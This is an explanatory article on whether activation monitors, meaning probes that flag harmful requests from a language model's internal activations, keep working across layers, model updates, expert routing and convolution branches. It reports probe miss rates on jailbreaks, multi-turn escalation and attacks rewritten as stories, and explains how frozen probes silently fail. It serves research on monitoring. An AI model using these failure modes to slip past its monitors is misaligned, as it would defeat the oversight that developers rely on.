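# Cross-layer consistency of feature placement and the transfer of activation monitors

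## Features, layers and activation monitors

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. The intermediate vectors, called activations, contain much information about the input that does not appear in the output, and a small classifier can often extract it. Developers of language models use such classifiers as activation monitors, which classify the activations while the model processes a request and flag, for example, an attempt to get help with a cyberattack.

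Each monitor is trained on one layer of one version of one model. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, has found patterns in where networks represent things. Similar features recur in the same kind of convolution branch, in the same kind of transformer module, or in experts that receive similar routing signals. These patterns alone don't show that a monitor trained in one of those places will also work in another, or in the same place after the model has changed. Understanding what else that conclusion requires takes some knowledge of how layers, features and monitors work.

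### Layers and their parts

In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a non-linear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most layers in current use have more internal structure. Training adjusts the weights, and a saved version of them is called a checkpoint. The same input generally produces different activations in different checkpoints.

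*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced an image classifier, GoogLeNet or InceptionV1, built largely from nine blocks with four parallel branches each. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and records the response at every position. The map of responses from one filter is called a channel. The first branch of a block uses 1×1 filters, which only mix the channels at a single position. The second reduces the number of channels with 1×1 filters and then applies 3×3 filters, and the third does the same with 5×5 filters. The fourth takes the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and then applies 1×1 filters. The block stacks the four outputs, which gives 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels in the first block and 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 = 480 in the second. A branch therefore keeps its type from block to block, but the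 number of channels in it and their numbering change. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that related features often gather in a single branch.

Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own and is simply the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ makes two additions:

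$$x^{\text{mid}}_l = x_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l(x_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = x^{\text{mid}}_l + \text{MLP}_l(x^{\text{mid}}_l).$$

The attention block, Attn, brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens. The MLP, or feedforward network, works on one token at a time and passes its vector through a wider hidden layer, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. (The equations leave out a step that rescales the input to each block.)

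Every block of a transformer adds its output to the same vector, the residual stream, whereas each Inception branch writes to its own channels. What a block adds stays in the sum until another block cancels it. This matters for the transfer of monitors because it gives neighbouring layers of one transformer some reason to share coordinates. This is not conclusive, since later blocks keep adding material, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase what earlier ones wrote. They also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, since rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models trained separately can therefore do the same computation along quite different axes.

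A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. For a token vector $h$ and $n$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_n$, the version set out in *AIMER* (2026) first computes one score per expert, $z = W_r h$. It keeps the set $\mathcal{E}$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, turns their scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the weighted outputs:

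$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{E}} e^{z_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}} g_i\, E_i(h).$$

The other experts do not run, so the compute per token grows with $k$, while the layer's capacity grows with $n$. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls this top-$k$ rule the de facto standard in modern language models.

Each layer has its own router matrix and its own experts, as the layer-by-layer notation of *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) makes explicit. Expert 7 in one layer shares only its number with expert 7 in the next; the architecture does not otherwise connect them. The combined output $y$, however, is added to the residual stream just as an ordinary MLP's output is. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) concludes that analyses of whole blocks carry over unchanged from ordinary ("dense") transformers, but analyses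 of the neurons inside the feedforward network do not, because the router may send two prompts to different experts and leave no common set of neurons to compare.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image, a French word, or a request for malware. In the usual model, each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. In the best-known example, the word vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the one for "queen".

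Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one by one rarely works as a way to find features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the axes fixed by the architecture need not match the directions that training settles on, and one axis can cut across several of them. The leading explanation for this mismatch is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$.

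*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present together, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur at once.

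Elhage and colleagues left open how far the toy results extend to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that more recent work has found interpretable features with a more complicated geometry than a single line. A classifier that measures along one direction may capture only part of such a feature.

To recover feature directions from a real model, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned vectors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted the TopK variant to large language models. For an activation $x$ it computes

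$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$
$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, produces a list of $n$ numbers, where $n is usually far larger than the dimension of $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the numbers that remain. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoder vector, the direction the SAE assigns to one feature, so *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the procedure as picking $k$ vectors out of $n$ and adding them with weights.

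SAEs are trained without labels, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate a feature to work out what it represents. Their reconstructions are also incomplete. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from a late layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A network may therefore have features that are missing from the SAE's dictionary.

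### Probes and how to score them

A probe starts from the other end. The developer already knows which property to look for, collects examples labelled as having it or lacking it, and fits a small classifier to the activations. A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ is a learned vector, the readout direction, and $b$ is a constant. The monitor raises a flag when the score passes a chosen threshold. The fitted $w$ is generally not the feature's own direction, because training also tilts it away from other features that would add noise to the score. A probe can thus suffer when those other features move, even if the one it monitors stays where it was.

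The most common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open-weight language models and obtained median AUROCs ranging from 0.85 for detecting personal information in text to 0.99 for distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones that resemble them.

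In deployment, the errors at one particular threshold matter more. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that it catches. If a service receives a million requests a day and a hundred of them are attacks, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80% catches eighty attacks and raises about ten thousand false alarms a day. Developers therefore often fix a tolerable false-positive rate first, say 1%, and report the recall at that rate.

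A model update can leave a monitor's AUROC unchanged but alter its performance at a fixed threshold. Suppose an update adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation. Every score then shifts by $w \cdot \delta$. This preserves the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, but a monitor using the old threshold may now flag nearly everything or nearly nothing.

### Monitors in use

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that evaluates the conversation. If that model is comparable to the first, it can double the cost of serving a request. A probe adds little delay and reuses activations that the monitored model already computes, which a text filter cannot access.

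Google has deployed such probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them, which focused on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks from activations halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% on test data, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite when those models were prompted to classify the same requests. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. When the probe classified the clear cases and Flash classified the uncertain 8% or so, the error was lower than for either alone, though the error bars are wide.

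Much of the paper concerns inputs unlike those in the training data. The table gives the share of attacks that three of the probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

| Type of attack | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that escalate over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
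| Known jailbreaks (tricks for evading safeguards) | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe collapses on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only 1/9,000 of the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight, but it still dilutes the signal when trained on short prompts. The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, which preserves evidence from a short passage. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. No design did well on the rewritten attacks without also flagging much harmless traffic.

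All these failures come from changes in the input. Changes to the model's weights are a separate hazard, and Kramár and colleagues did not test a trained probe on an updated model. Duan found that frozen probes, which are applied unchanged to a new checkpoint, often lose accuracy after fine-tuning.

### What reuse would save

When a developer replaces the model under a monitor, some of the labelled training data can be reused. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled much of the data for the Gemini probes, whose training set held only 3,175 examples. A label such as "this prompt asks for an attack" describes the text, so the developer can run the same prompts through the new model and fit a new probe with little extra work. Labels that depend on what the model does may have to be made again. In the set of rewritten attacks, for instance, Kramár and colleagues counted an attack as successful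 only if the model's own answer was harmful, and a new model will answer differently. For monitors of deception or of compliance with harmful requests, all the labels can depend on the model's behaviour in this way, and a reusable probe would save a good deal of work.

Reuse would also save the developer from having to choose a layer and fit the probes needed to make that choice. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points at a single layer and kept the one that did best on validation data. Repeating this at other layers to find the best one would multiply the work.

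Validation multiplies faster still. Duan's test of two models, four monitors, twelve kinds of update, six layers and five training samples comes to 2,880 combinations. Here a frozen probe saves the least, because it goes on producing scores whether or not they still mean anything, and only a fresh measurement on labelled data exposes the failure. A developer could safely cut that measurement down only with some general reason to expect the old probe to work. Consistent placement of features is a candidate for such a reason. The argument from it to the conclusion that a monitor trained at one layer or checkpoint will work at another has three premises:

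1. *Similar features recur in corresponding places.* The property that the monitor detects has to be present at the second layer or checkpoint, in a part of the network that counts as the same place as the first.
2. *They are readable there in the same coordinates.* Suppose the second place holds the activations of the first, rotated by a matrix $R$. The information is intact and a new probe would find it, but the old one computes $w \cdot (Rh) + b$, measures along the wrong direction, and can drop to chance.
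3. *Both facts survive changes to the weights.* Fine-tuning or further training could move a feature to another part of the network, or leave it in place and turn its direction, and either change could defeat a frozen probe.

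## What counts as the same place in two layers

The first premise is that similar features recur in corresponding places. Places can correspond by type, index or function, and two places that correspond in one sense often do not correspond in another.

Correspondence by type pairs parts that have the same architecture, such as the 5×5 branches of two successive Inception blocks or the MLPs of layers 8 and 9. We can identify these pairs from the network's design without measuring anything. But type is often too coarse. All 64 experts in a mixture-of-experts layer may have the same design, so type isn't enough to match one of them to a given expert in the next layer.

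Correspondence by index pairs parts that have the same number in each layer. Whether the pairing is meaningful depends on whether the model connects those parts. A transformer adds coordinate 7 of the residual stream at layer 8 directly to coordinate 7 at layer 9, but it has no similar connection between expert 7 in layer 8 and expert 7 in layer 9.

Two parts correspond by function if they do the same job, for instance by responding to the same inputs. This sense matters most for monitoring, and it is the only one that requires an experiment to establish. A part may have several functional counterparts in the next layer, or none. Parts of different types can also correspond by function, since an attention block in one layer may write the kind of information that an MLP writes in another. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, argues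 that type and function coincide in one image classifier, where similar features gather in the same kind of branch from block to block. This is an empirical finding that the architecture does not guarantee.

### Why an expert's number means nothing

In the notation used earlier for a mixture-of-experts layer, let $w_i$ be row $i$ of the router matrix, so that expert $i$ gets the score $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. Take any reordering $\tau$ of the numbers $1, \dots, n$, and build a new layer by moving each expert together with its router row:

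$$w'_i = w_{\tau(i)}, \qquad E'_i = E_{\tau(i)}.$$

Each expert keeps its old score under a new number. The same $k$ experts therefore come out on top, with the same weights $g$, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms:

$$y' = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}'} g'_i\, E'_i(h) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{E}} g_j\, E_j(h) = y.$$

Suppose a layer has three experts with scores 2, 0 and 1, and $k = 2$. The layer runs experts 1 and 3 with weights 0.73 and 0.27. If we reverse the numbering, the scores become 1, 0 and 2, and the layer runs the same two networks, now numbered 3 and 1, with the same weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

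Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove this both for routers that use every expert and for top-$k$ routers, excluding inputs on which two scores tie. They also prove a partial converse. Under conditions that rule out degenerate cases, such as two experts that compute the same function, the only other change of this kind to the router is adding the same vector to every row.

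We could therefore renumber the experts in layer 9 and leave layer 8 alone. The model would give the same output for every input, but "expert 7 in layers 8 and 9" would now refer to a different pair. If a study found that experts with the same number resemble each other, the cause would have to be something that links the numbers across layers, such as the way the developers initialised the weights or a router that several layers share.

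The argument also covers the neurons of an MLP, the channels within a convolution branch and the features of an SAE. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) compared SAEs from adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 and found large differences in all the weights when they paired features by index. The argument does not cover the axes of the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the same stream, so any change to the axes must be made in every layer at once.

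Expert numbers can still be useful for comparing checkpoints of the same model. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and adjusts them in small steps, so expert 7 after an update is a modified version of expert 7 before it. Experts with the same number in two models trained from separate random starts have no such connection.

### A block that repeats

Some networks remove the problem of finding the same place. A looped transformer applies one block of layers again and again, and the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) writes the basic form as

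$$h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1,$$

with the same weights $\theta$ on every pass. (Some designs add a few weights specific to each pass.) The third layer of the block on pass 2 is the very same component as the third layer on pass 5. Type and index agree by construction, and only the activations differ.

Even the same weights can carry out different operations, depending partly on the activations they receive. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small models to follow a path of eight steps through a graph by repeating a two-layer block six or eight times. When they decoded the model's prediction after each pass, some passes had advanced by one step and others by two, while later passes stayed at the answer. They then froze the block and trained linear maps to adjust the activations entering it. An extra pass moved one step further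 in 99.6% of test cases with one map, and two steps further in 98.2% with another.

How much the activations differ from pass to pass depends on the model. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped language models. In three of them, each layer of the block soon reached its own fixed point and produced nearly the same activation on every later pass. A frozen probe moved between two late passes of such a model would receive nearly the same input. In the fourth, Ouro, the activations kept drifting.

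Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, show that "the same place" can also depend on which later activation is used for the comparison. For each layer and pass, they computed the average derivative of a later activation with respect to the current one, giving a matrix that describes how a small change in the current activation would affect the later one. When they took the later activation from the end of a pass, matrices fitted separately for passes 8 and 12 of the looped model Huginn had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, and the corresponding average for Ouro was 0.885. When they used Ouro's final output instead, a layer's effect depended on which pass it ran in. Matrices for the same layer on different passes had an average similarity of 0.676, no higher than the 0.711 average for all pairs of layers.

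Wang and Reid conclude that a readout fitted on one pass can work on the others, provided it targets the end of its own pass. That condition applies even though this is as favourable a case as one could design. Their readout is also computed from the model's own derivatives, unlike a frozen classifier for, say, harmful requests.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

Once two places have been paired, a claim that the network is consistent between them may refer to the pattern of weights, the kind of feature, the direction of the feature or the readout. A frozen monitor works at the second place only if the readout is consistent, meaning that $w \cdot h + b$ still separates positive from negative examples there, and the other three kinds of consistency don't guarantee this.

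Similar weights are not enough, as the looped models show. Nor is it enough for two networks to compute the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse a network with two linear layers and output $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1,$$

so one can transform the hidden layer almost at will and have the next layer undo the change. To illustrate, they chose weights that solve a classification task perfectly while the hidden activations of the items trace the outline of an elephant. The freedom shrinks if the network must also tolerate noise in its weights. The similarities between the items' activations then have to reflect the task. Even so, the most constrained solutions they describe are unique only up to a rotation or reflection, and a rotation is all it takes to defeat a frozen probe.

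For the same reason, finding the same kind of feature in both layers is not enough. A probe can fail in the next layer even if the direction it monitors is unchanged, since training also fits the probe to the features around that direction. Suppose an activation has the form $h = y\,a + n\,b$, with $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (1, 1)$, where $y$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for the rest, and $n$ is an unrelated feature that varies randomly with variance 1. The best readout direction is $w = (1, -1)$, since $w \cdot a = 1$ and $w \cdot b = 0$, so the score equals $y$ exactly. Now suppose that in the next layer $a$ stays the same and $b$ becomes $(1, -1)$. The old probe then computes $y + 2n$, and if $n$ has a normal distribution, the AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.64.

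Neuroscientists meet this problem when they decode brain recordings. The usual remedy, which *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* and *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* both use, is the Haufe transformation. For a single probe it reads

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\sigma_s^2},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the probe's score. In the first layer of the example it turns $w = (1, -1)$ back into $a = (1, 0)$, provided $y$ and $n$ are uncorrelated. Anyone who wants to know whether a feature has moved should compare the transformed vectors. Someone who wants to know whether the old monitor still works has to look at the scores.

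A readout that works at one layer can fail at the next. This happens in Huginn, a model whose repeated block consists of four transformer layers, R1 to R4. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the model arithmetic questions and decoded the activations after each layer in two ways. The logit lens, which applies the model's final vocabulary matrix directly, produced mostly numbers at R1, R2 and R3 and almost none at R4. The coda lens first passes the activation through the model's two closing layers. With this decoder, nearly all the top words at R4 were numbers, while virtually none were at R1 and R2. The R4 activations therefore contained number information that the logit lens failed to recover, even though it had worked on the three layers before.

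A readout can also keep working when much else changes. Its score depends only on the activation's component along $w$, so everything perpendicular to $w$ could be rearranged without changing any decisions.

### Measures of correspondence

Researchers use several measures to compare places, and each bears on a different kind of consistency.

The simplest applies when the parts of a layer write to separate channels, as Inception branches do. For a decoder vector $d$ and a branch $B$, the share of the squared norm inside the branch is

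$$s_B(d) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} d_i^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}.$$

With five channels and $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0, 0)$, a branch containing only the third channel has a share of 0.64. If the vector pointed in a random direction, the expected share would be the branch's fraction of the channels, here 0.2. This chance level is also 0.2 for the 5×5 branch in GoogLeNet's second block, which has 96 of the 480 channels.

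How concentrated a feature appears in a branch depends on whether the norm is squared. Bozoukov reports an animal feature with about 40% of its total norm in a 5×5 branch that holds 64 of its block's 512 channels. If that is a share of the squared norm, it is more than three times the chance level of 12.5%. If it is a ratio of unsquared norms, it corresponds to only 16% of the squared norm, barely above chance. The chance level also assumes that activations are of similar size across channels. A branch with generally larger activations will have a larger share of almost every feature.

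To compare directions in two layers that share a space, one can take each decoder vector $d_i$ from one SAE and find its best cosine match in the other:

$$c_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert}.$$

Suppose the first SAE has two features in a plane, at angles of 0° and 40°, and the second has two at 20° and 100°. Both features of the first SAE are closest to the one at 20°, with a cosine of 0.94, so the average cosine for the closest matches is 0.94 even though neither is matched to the feature at 100°.

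One-to-one matching forbids such sharing. It looks for the permutation $\pi$ that gives the highest average,

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm can find without trying every permutation. In the example, it pairs 0° with 20° and 40° with 100°. The cosines are 0.94 and 0.50, and the average drops to 0.72. Balagansky and colleagues use a variant that minimises the squared distance between vectors, after rescaling them to allow for the growth of activations in later layers. One-to-one matching has its own weakness, since it has to break up a feature that really does split into two.

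Either kind of cosine needs a baseline, because the best match among many candidates is always somewhat similar, even by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.08. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the true baseline is higher. As a baseline, *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, computes the matched cosine for two random dictionaries of the same size.

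Correlation of activations ignores directions altogether. It runs both layers on the same inputs and asks whether two features are active at the same times:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\text{cov}(z_i, z'_j)}{\sigma(z_i)\, \sigma(z'_j)}.$$

Two features with activations of 0, 0, 3, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 6, 0, 2 on the same five tokens have a correlation of exactly 1, even if their decoder vectors are perpendicular. A high correlation is evidence that the features are of the same kind, but not evidence about whether a frozen probe can read the feature. Even as evidence of kind it can mislead, because features for two different things that usually appear together also correlate. *PhysSAE* reports both correlations and cosines because the two can behave differently.

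Orthogonal Procrustes alignment compares whole sets of activations. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the activations of two layers on the same inputs. The method finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that best superimposes one set of points on the other, and then measures the distance that remains:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2 \lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*.$$

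Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Take two inputs with activations $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in the first layer and $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ in the second. The raw squared distance is 10, and the cosine between the two activations of each input is 0. But the formula gives $5 + 5 - 2 \times 5 = 0$, because a quarter turn maps the first layer's activations onto the second's. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ scores the inputs 2 and 0 in the first layer, but 0 and −1 in the second. Rotating $w$ by the same quarter turn, to $(0, 1)$, gives scores of 2 and 0 in the second layer.

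*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, by Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), extends the method to many layers by rotating each one towards a common template $M$ to minimise $\sum_\ell \lVert X_\ell Q_\ell - M \rVert_F^2$. They applied it to the part of the activation that a router can detect, and found a common structure across layers that was weak in the raw coordinates and much stronger after alignment.

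A frozen monitor can fail even when two layers fit well after alignment, because the alignment removes the difference between them that would cause the failure. Fits can also be spurious. A few random points in a space of many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, so a rotation can line up almost any such set with any other. Testing the fitted rotation on new inputs helps guard against this. Labzin and colleagues also shuffled the pairing of tokens between layers. This removed nearly all the benefit of alignment, which suggests that the structure they found was real.

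### When the SAE is at fault

Measures based on decoder vectors assume that an SAE finds the features that are there. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed that set their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so they were not simply noise.

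Other set-ups give higher figures. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, using a looser test that required a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average matched cosine of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model. The findings conflict on which design is more reliable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than the older ReLU kind, but in a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, TopK recovered the known features far better, scoring 0.97 against 0.63.

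Training an SAE for longer helps its features match those of a reference SAE, but reconstruction, the usual check on quality, does not show when it has trained enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts of data. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct a layer about equally well with largely different features.

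Gerasimov and colleagues found part of the explanation. The features that rarely reappeared had little effect on reconstruction, and although they differed individually from run to run, together they spanned much the same subspace. If a concept occupies a plane, two SAEs may describe it with different pairs of axes. Comparing individual features would then show a mismatch even though the layers agree, and comparing subspaces would avoid this error.

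A match rate between two layers means little without the match rate for two SAEs trained on the *same* layer from different seeds. If layers 8 and 9 share 28% of their features and two runs on layer 8 share 30%, the layers are about as similar as the method can show. Reusing a seed across layers can make them look too similar, because the shared starting point may align features that separate runs would have described differently. Balagansky and colleagues used a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind and found that matched features in Gemma 2 kept similar meanings for about five layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they warn that the result probably depends on this.

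## Convolutional networks: branches and repeated filters

AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had two branches in its first two layers so that it could be trained efficiently on two graphics processors. The branches exchanged no information until after the second layer. After training, one branch had black-and-white filters for edges and stripes, while the other had filters for broad patches of colour. Both branches had the same design, so this specialisation must have arisen during training.

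Voss and colleagues named the effect branch specialisation and looked for it deeper in networks. Their clearest examples come from InceptionV1, whose nine blocks are named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Bozoukov later argued that the same specialisations recur from block to block. Other researchers found nearly identical filters in every layer of a newer kind of convolutional network. Both findings are weaker support than they first appear for the premise that similar features recur in corresponding places.

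### Related features in one branch

In mixed3a, nine neurons distinguish colour from black and white. All nine are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the block's 256 channels. If the nine had fallen into channels at random, the first would be in that branch with probability 32/256, the second with probability 31/255, and so on:

$$\frac{32}{256} \times \frac{31}{255} \times \cdots \times \frac{24}{248} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-9}.$$

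That is about 2.5 in a billion. In mixed3b, all 30 neurons related to curves (including circles, spirals and S-shapes) are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the 480 channels. The same calculation gives about $1.7 \times 10^{-23}$.

Voss and colleagues chose these groups after looking at the network, which made them more likely to find a coincidence. But even if they had checked 100 kinds of feature in all four branches of all nine blocks (3,600 combinations), the chance of finding a coincidence as unlikely as the first would still be under 1 in 100,000.

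A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the neurons as independent. Detectors for curves at different angles use many of the same inputs, so they may well end up in the same branch. If the nine colour neurons in mixed3a had been placed as a single group, the chance of finding them in the 5×5 branch would be nearer 1 in 8. The calculation therefore strongly supports the claim that related features cluster, but is only weak evidence that they favour a particular branch.

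Specialisation is also much clearer in some places than in others. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues found dozens of small clusters that they could not confidently tell from noise. The clear cases are mostly in branches that make up a small part of their layer.

### Why clusters form

Voss and colleagues suggest that training creates a feedback loop within a branch. It pushes the first part to form features that the second part can use, and the second part to form features that it can build from what the first part supplies. The second part may have few channels to build from. In InceptionV1's mixed3a layer, according to the channel counts that Szegedy and colleagues give, the 5×5 branch reduces 192 input channels to 16, then computes all 32 of its outputs from those 16. Once several of the 16 carry colour, training can easily add another colour detector to the branch, and each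 new detector makes the colour channels more useful.

This loop operates within a single block. The block then stacks the outputs of its four branches, and every branch of the next block receives the whole stack as input. The loop therefore gives us no reason to expect the next block's 5×5 branch to specialise in the same thing.

Branches can specialise even when they have identical designs. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, studied networks that add up the outputs of $M$ identical branches, $f(x) = \sum_k v_k(x)$, which differ only in their random starting weights. For a branch with weights $\theta_k$, the gradient of the training loss $L$ is

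$$\nabla_{\theta_k} L = \left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}.$$

The second factor is the same for every branch, and it vanishes once the combined output is right. If one branch learns to handle an example early, training no longer pushes the others to learn it. When 16 small branches were trained to classify images, one became most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another about whole bodies. Some branches contributed almost nothing, and in a toy regression problem, adding branches mostly increased the number of these.

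These branches start out interchangeable, so the random starting weights determine which role each one takes on. Swapping two whole branches would leave the sum unchanged, just as renumbering the experts leaves a mixture-of-experts layer unchanged. After retraining, we could expect the same set of roles across the branches, but not that branch 10 would have the same role as before.

This distinction matters for the best evidence of consistency between networks. Voss and colleagues report that AlexNet's split between colour and black-and-white recurs when they retrain the network. The split also appears in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, including when they are trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, instead of the usual ImageNet photographs.

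They suspected that the branches expose a structure that ordinary networks also have. To test this, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and computed the singular value decomposition of their absolute values to find the main patterns of connection between neurons. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate neurons by spatial frequency, or how fine the detail they respond to is. Versions trained on ImageNet and on Places both showed this.

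The second pattern suggested that a network with more branches would also divide its early features by frequency. Voss and colleagues then trained a small model with four branches in its first layer. One branch specialised in fine black-and-white patterns, another in medium, mostly black-and-white patterns, a third in medium colour patterns and the last in coarse colour patterns. This is good evidence that the grouping of early features is reproducible, but it does not show that the groups keep the same places in later layers.

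### From one block to the next

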